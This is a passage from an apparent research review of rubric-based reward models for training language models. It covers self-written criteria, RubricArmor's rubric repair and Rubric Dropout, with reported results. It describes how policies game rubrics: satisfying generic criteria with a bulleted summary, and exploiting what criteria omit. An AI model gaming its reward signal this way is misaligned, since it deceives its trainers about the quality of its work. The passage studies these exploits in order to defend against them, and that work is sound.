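The judges in these experiments applied criteria that they hadn't written. Judges that write their own criteria should make the same kinds of errors in applying them, because checking whether an answer meets a criterion is the same task either way. Writing the criteria may also add a new weakness, since RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM read the answers first, so the policy can influence the standard it has to meet. An answer that lists fifteen facts might lead the judge to write a criterion for comprehensiveness, which the same answer then satisfies. A judge prone to spurious correctness would be especially vulnerable to this.

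Incomplete criteria are likely to carry over as well. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model-written rubric for a question about the capital of France. The rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that gives Paris but places it in Asia earns full marks.

Their experiments suggest that a model has trouble finding such gaps by rereading its own rubric. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote rubrics directly from the prompts, a separate judge using them picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. Having the model criticize and revise its rubrics raised this only to 71.7%. In the full method, the model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another check confirms the defect, and the model repairs the rubric, for up to seven rounds. This raised the judge's accuracy to 77.1% with hardly any increase in the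 number of criteria.

Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also scored higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Qwen2.5-3B scored 24.3 with the repaired rubrics and 18.2 with the direct ones, but the stronger Qwen3-4B gained little, scoring 42.4 and 41.7. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not track undeserved credits during training, so these gains are only indirect evidence that the repaired rubrics are harder to exploit.

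Writing criteria for each prompt doesn't prevent exploitation by itself, since policies exploited the RubricHub rubrics, which were specific to their prompts but fixed throughout training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rubric exploitation as overfitting to a point estimate, which suggests that changing the criteria during training might help. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step and scoring all the answers to a prompt on the remaining criteria.

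GPT-4o-mini provided the reward for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the reference. Dropping about half the criteria raised the policy's average reference score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. The best scores during training hardly differed, so dropout helped by slowing the decline that followed. In science, the policy's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what matters.

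Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that generic criteria such as "well-organized" are the easiest to exploit because they recur in many rubrics. A policy can satisfy them all by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, which fits this explanation.

A judge that writes fresh criteria could vary them more than dropout does, since dropout only selects from a fixed list. But the variation helps only if the new criteria reward different things. If a judge asks for good organization in 80% of its rubrics, the bulleted summary earns reward 80% of the time, however the judge words the request. A calculation in *Rubric Dropout* is consistent with this. Averaged over many random selections, and before GRPO's normalization, dropout shrinks every answer's advantage by the same factor, so narrow tricks become less reliable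 but still earn reward on average.

Writing new criteria at every step therefore probably makes it harder for a policy to exploit the wording of one criterion, but no harder to exploit a preference that runs through all the criteria or a quality that they all omit. It may even make omissions easier to exploit, because no one can review the criteria before training and add what is missing. This is an inference, since none of these experiments trained a policy with a judge that wrote new criteria at every step.

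An overall verdict that doesn't depend on the criteria could catch some of what they omit. Weng and colleagues include one in their reward but phase it out during training. The results in medicine are a reason to keep it throughout, since longer training on a rubric gives a policy more opportunity to exploit what the rubric leaves out.
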